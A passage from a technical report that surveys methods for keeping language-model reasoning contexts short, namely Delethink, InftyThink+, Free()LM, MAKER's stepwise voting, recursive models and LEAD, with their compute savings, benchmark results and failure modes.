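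Most problems in this report don't have this property. A Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks takes longer to describe than one with 10, and a formula with more variables has more values to keep track of. A model trained on small versions would also have to learn to handle longer summaries. Brösamle and Eckstein leave open which other tasks allow such extreme generalisation.

### How much computation short segments save

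For a million tokens in one context, each attention head processes about 500 billion pairs of tokens. For 10,000 tokens, it processes about 50 million. If a model writes the million tokens in 100 separate segments of 10,000, each head therefore processes about 5 billion pairs in total, a hundredth as many.

Carrying information from one segment to the next reduces the saving:

| How the model produces a million tokens of reasoning | Pairs per attention head |
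|---|---|
| one context | 500 billion |
| 100 segments of 10,000, with nothing carried over | 5 billion |
| the same, with a summary of 1,000 tokens at the start and end of each segment | 7.2 billion |
| windows of 10,000, each starting with the last 5,000 tokens of the one before | 10 billion |

The total computation falls by less, because the rest of the network does the same work for every token regardless of context length. With the figures for Qwen3-32B given earlier, splitting one long context into 100 separate segments reduces the arithmetic to about a fifteenth and the key-value cache to a hundredth.

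### Language models that keep only part of their reasoning

In mathematics, no standard program supplies the state that a summary should contain. Three groups have found different ways to train a language model without one. The following table compares what their methods keep:

| Method | What stays in the context | What the method removes | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delethink | the question, the first 100 tokens of reasoning and the last 4,000 | everything in between | whenever the context reaches about 8,000 tokens |
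| InftyThink+ | the question and the latest summary | all other reasoning | when the model decides to summarise |
| Free()LM | everything that isn't marked as redundant | the marked passages | after every 5,000 new tokens |

Delethink, introduced in *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025), is the simplest of these methods. The model has to repeat any result it will need later before that result is deleted from its context, and it is never asked for a summary. Reinforcement learning rewards the chains that reach the right answer despite the deletions.

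A model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained with Delethink on about 40,000 competition problems, with up to 24,000 tokens of reasoning per problem. On three mathematics competitions, it scored higher than the same model trained to reason in a single context of 24,000 tokens. The two were about equal on science questions and programming. When allowed to reason for longer than in training, the single-context model soon stopped improving, while the Delethink model continued to improve up to 128,000 tokens. After further training with up to 96,000 tokens, the Delethink model solved 49% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American competition for school students, using 36,000 tokens on average.

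Delethink saves little time at 24,000 tokens, where a training step took 215 seconds instead of 249. The saving grows as chains get longer. For chains that average 94,000 tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training would take 7 months on one H100, a common AI processor, compared with 27 months for ordinary reasoning. At a million tokens, they calculate that Delethink needs a seventeenth of the arithmetic. The number of attention pairs alone would fall about 60-fold, but the model also has to process the carried-over tokens twice.

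Larger models can work this way without additional training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model kept most of their accuracy with windows of 16,000 tokens, though they did worse with 8,000. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that people's written reasoning, which language models learn from, may already repeat the results that later steps need.

*InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model choose when to summarise its reasoning and what to include. To give the model examples of the format, the researchers first split existing reasoning into segments of up to about 6,000 tokens and had another model write summaries of up to 1,000 tokens. They then used reinforcement learning to reward complete runs of up to five segments. Every segment in a run receives the same reward, so a useful early summary is rewarded when it leads to a correct answer.

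In a second version, the reward for a correct answer also depends on the number of segments m:

reward = 1 − ((m − 1)/5)²

A correct answer is worth 1 if it takes one segment, 0.84 if it takes three and 0.36 if it takes five. A wrong answer gets nothing, so stopping early doesn't help unless the answer is right. The table gives averages over four sets of mathematics and science questions. The ordinary models also had reinforcement learning:

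| Base model and method | Accuracy | Tokens | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, ordinary reasoning | 47.3% | 14,450 | 149 |
| the same, InftyThink+ | 54.0% | 20,020 | 100 |
| the same, with a reward for fewer segments | 50.6% | 10,660 | 48 |
| 4 billion parameters, ordinary reasoning | 57.1% | 13,630 | 535 |
| the same, InftyThink+ | 58.7% | 15,690 | 265 |
| the same, with a reward for fewer segments | 56.7% | 10,320 | 155 |

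The smaller InftyThink+ model wrote 39% more tokens than the ordinary one, so its higher accuracy might partly come from reasoning for longer. But the version with the second reward was also more accurate than the ordinary model and wrote fewer tokens. For the larger model, the gain in accuracy was small and disappeared with the second reward. The saving in time was large in both cases.

Free()LM deletes individual passages and leaves the rest unchanged. In *Free()*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) add a small set of extra weights to a model and switch them on after every 5,000 tokens. With these weights on, the model reads its reasoning and outputs the opening and closing words of each passage it labels as useless. A program then deletes those passages, and the model continues with the extra weights off.

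To obtain training examples, Zheng and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest deletions in 1,000 chains of thought. They ran the model eight times from the full text and eight times from the shortened text, and used a deletion only if it didn't reduce accuracy. About 6,600 of 8,000 suggestions passed this test. On six sets of hard questions, the average results were:

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary reasoning | Accuracy with Free()LM | Change in response length |
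|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 44.2% | 48.1% | −21% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 57.5% | 62.3% | −12% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 69.2% | 70.5% | −26% |

The weights trained for the 8-billion-parameter model also worked as a separate service for cleaning up other models' reasoning. They raised DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's accuracy on olympiad problems from 83.5% to 85.9% and shortened its responses by 46%.

Free()LM shortens the context but takes longer to answer. On the largest Qwen model, the key-value cache shrank from 6.1 to 3.3 GB, while the time per answer rose from 353 to 552 seconds. The model has to write the deletion commands, recompute the keys and values of all text after a deleted passage, and sometimes restore something it shouldn't have deleted. Zheng and colleagues estimate that editing the cache directly would reduce the delay to about 20%, but they haven't built this into their main system.

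Free()LM's most striking result is on questions for which the largest model normally wrote more than 80,000 tokens. Free()LM raised the model's accuracy on these from zero, but the paper gives the new accuracy as about 50% in one place and 28% in another. There were also few such questions, so this result is the least certain.

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex also shorten their contexts, which their developers call *compaction*. When a session approaches the context limit, the model summarises the work so far and continues from the summary. Unlike a model that reasons about a mathematics problem entirely in text, an agent keeps its files on disk, so it can reread a detail that the summary left out.

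### One request for each step

A program outside the model can also divide the task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes MAKER, a system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi without error. Each request contained only what the model needed to make one move and report the new position. The context therefore stayed short, and relatively small models without extended reasoning were enough.

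Short contexts alone wouldn't have been enough, because even rare errors would ruin so long a run. MAKER asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer has k more votes than any other. It also discards answers in the wrong format, since a formatting mistake can be a sign that the reasoning is wrong too. If each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes agree, the probability of choosing the correct move is

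1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For p = 99% and k = 3, the chance of a wrong move is about one in a million, which gives a 34% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves. Using k = 4 raises the chance of completing them to 98.9% and requires about four votes per move. Even with p = 90%, a lead of eight votes (k = 8) would give a 97.6% chance of success.

This method needs a person to define the steps and decide what each request should contain. The correct answer must also be more likely than any wrong one. If p is 40%, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a correct move to 23%.

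Recursive models learn to divide the problem themselves. Yang, Srebro and Li trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to solve logic puzzles by trying a value for one variable and opening a new context for the remaining problem. It was right on 98% of easy puzzles, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones, where guessing would give 50%. It had not been trained on any hard puzzles. Much larger general-purpose models scored at most 53% on the hard puzzles, but they had no special training for the task, so the Go experiment is a fairer test of recursion.

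### Lost facts, lasting errors and large working states

Deleting text can remove something the model still needs. In one geometry problem, Gemini marked the passage that set up the coordinates as redundant, and the reasoning model had to write it again. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by only 1.3 percentage points when Gemini chose the deletions, compared with 3.9 for the trained version. An older method that removes tokens based on how much attention they have received lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. Zheng and colleagues found that such deletions broke up the chain of reasoning and left the model repeating itself.

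The information a summary needs to contain also depends on the model that reads it. After the first stage of InftyThink+ training, Yan and colleagues replaced the model's summaries with ones by another model, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 29.5% to 32.4%. After reinforcement learning, the same replacement lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 48.4%, apparently because the model had learned to write summaries that suited how it continued its reasoning. The timing of summaries also mattered, as accuracy fell to 48.4% when they forced the fully trained model to summarise after every 5,000 tokens.

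Mathematics is an easy test for these methods because the question always stays in the context. If a summary omits an intermediate result, the model can derive it again, as it did with the coordinates. It can't recover a fact from a long document once that fact is no longer in the context, so Aghajohari and colleagues say their method would never work for finding information in long texts.

A wrong statement in a summary can do more damage than an omission, because the model no longer has the working that would reveal the mistake. In a recursive model, a wrong answer to a subproblem can corrupt any later result that depends on it. Yang, Srebro and Li point out that this also happens in an ordinary chain of thought, and that closing a context at least discards the other mistakes in it.

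When each request contains a single step, the model cannot detect an earlier error. Pushkin and Abbé designed LEAD to let it do so without restoring the full record. LEAD first samples the next move several times. If the answers disagree, the model plans eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the system takes a vote among these plans. Planning ahead can reveal that a move leads to a contradiction.

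With 12 pieces on each side in Checkers Jumping, o4-mini succeeded in 16% of attempts when it voted on single moves and in 56% with LEAD. With 13 pieces, LEAD succeeded in 76%, while voting on single moves failed. Looking ahead made o4-mini slightly less accurate on easy moves, so LEAD looks ahead only when the votes disagree, and it can't help when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models do poorly on different moves, which suggests that votes from several models could catch some of these errors.

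The third difficulty is that some tasks need a large working state. Aghajohari and colleagues looked for a task that would defeat Delethink and chose crosswords, where the solver has to remember every word found so far. Without special training, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 did about as well with Delethink as with ordinary reasoning on 7×7 grids, but worse with it on 14×14 grids.

Aghajohari and colleagues write that the grid and its entries can outgrow the text carried from one segment to the next. But a 14×14 grid has only 196 squares, so a compact copy of its letters should fit in a few thousand tokens. The models may instead have failed to write out the whole grid before the earlier text disappeared, and training could teach them to do so. If the necessary information doesn't fit in the window, the model has to store some of it elsewhere.
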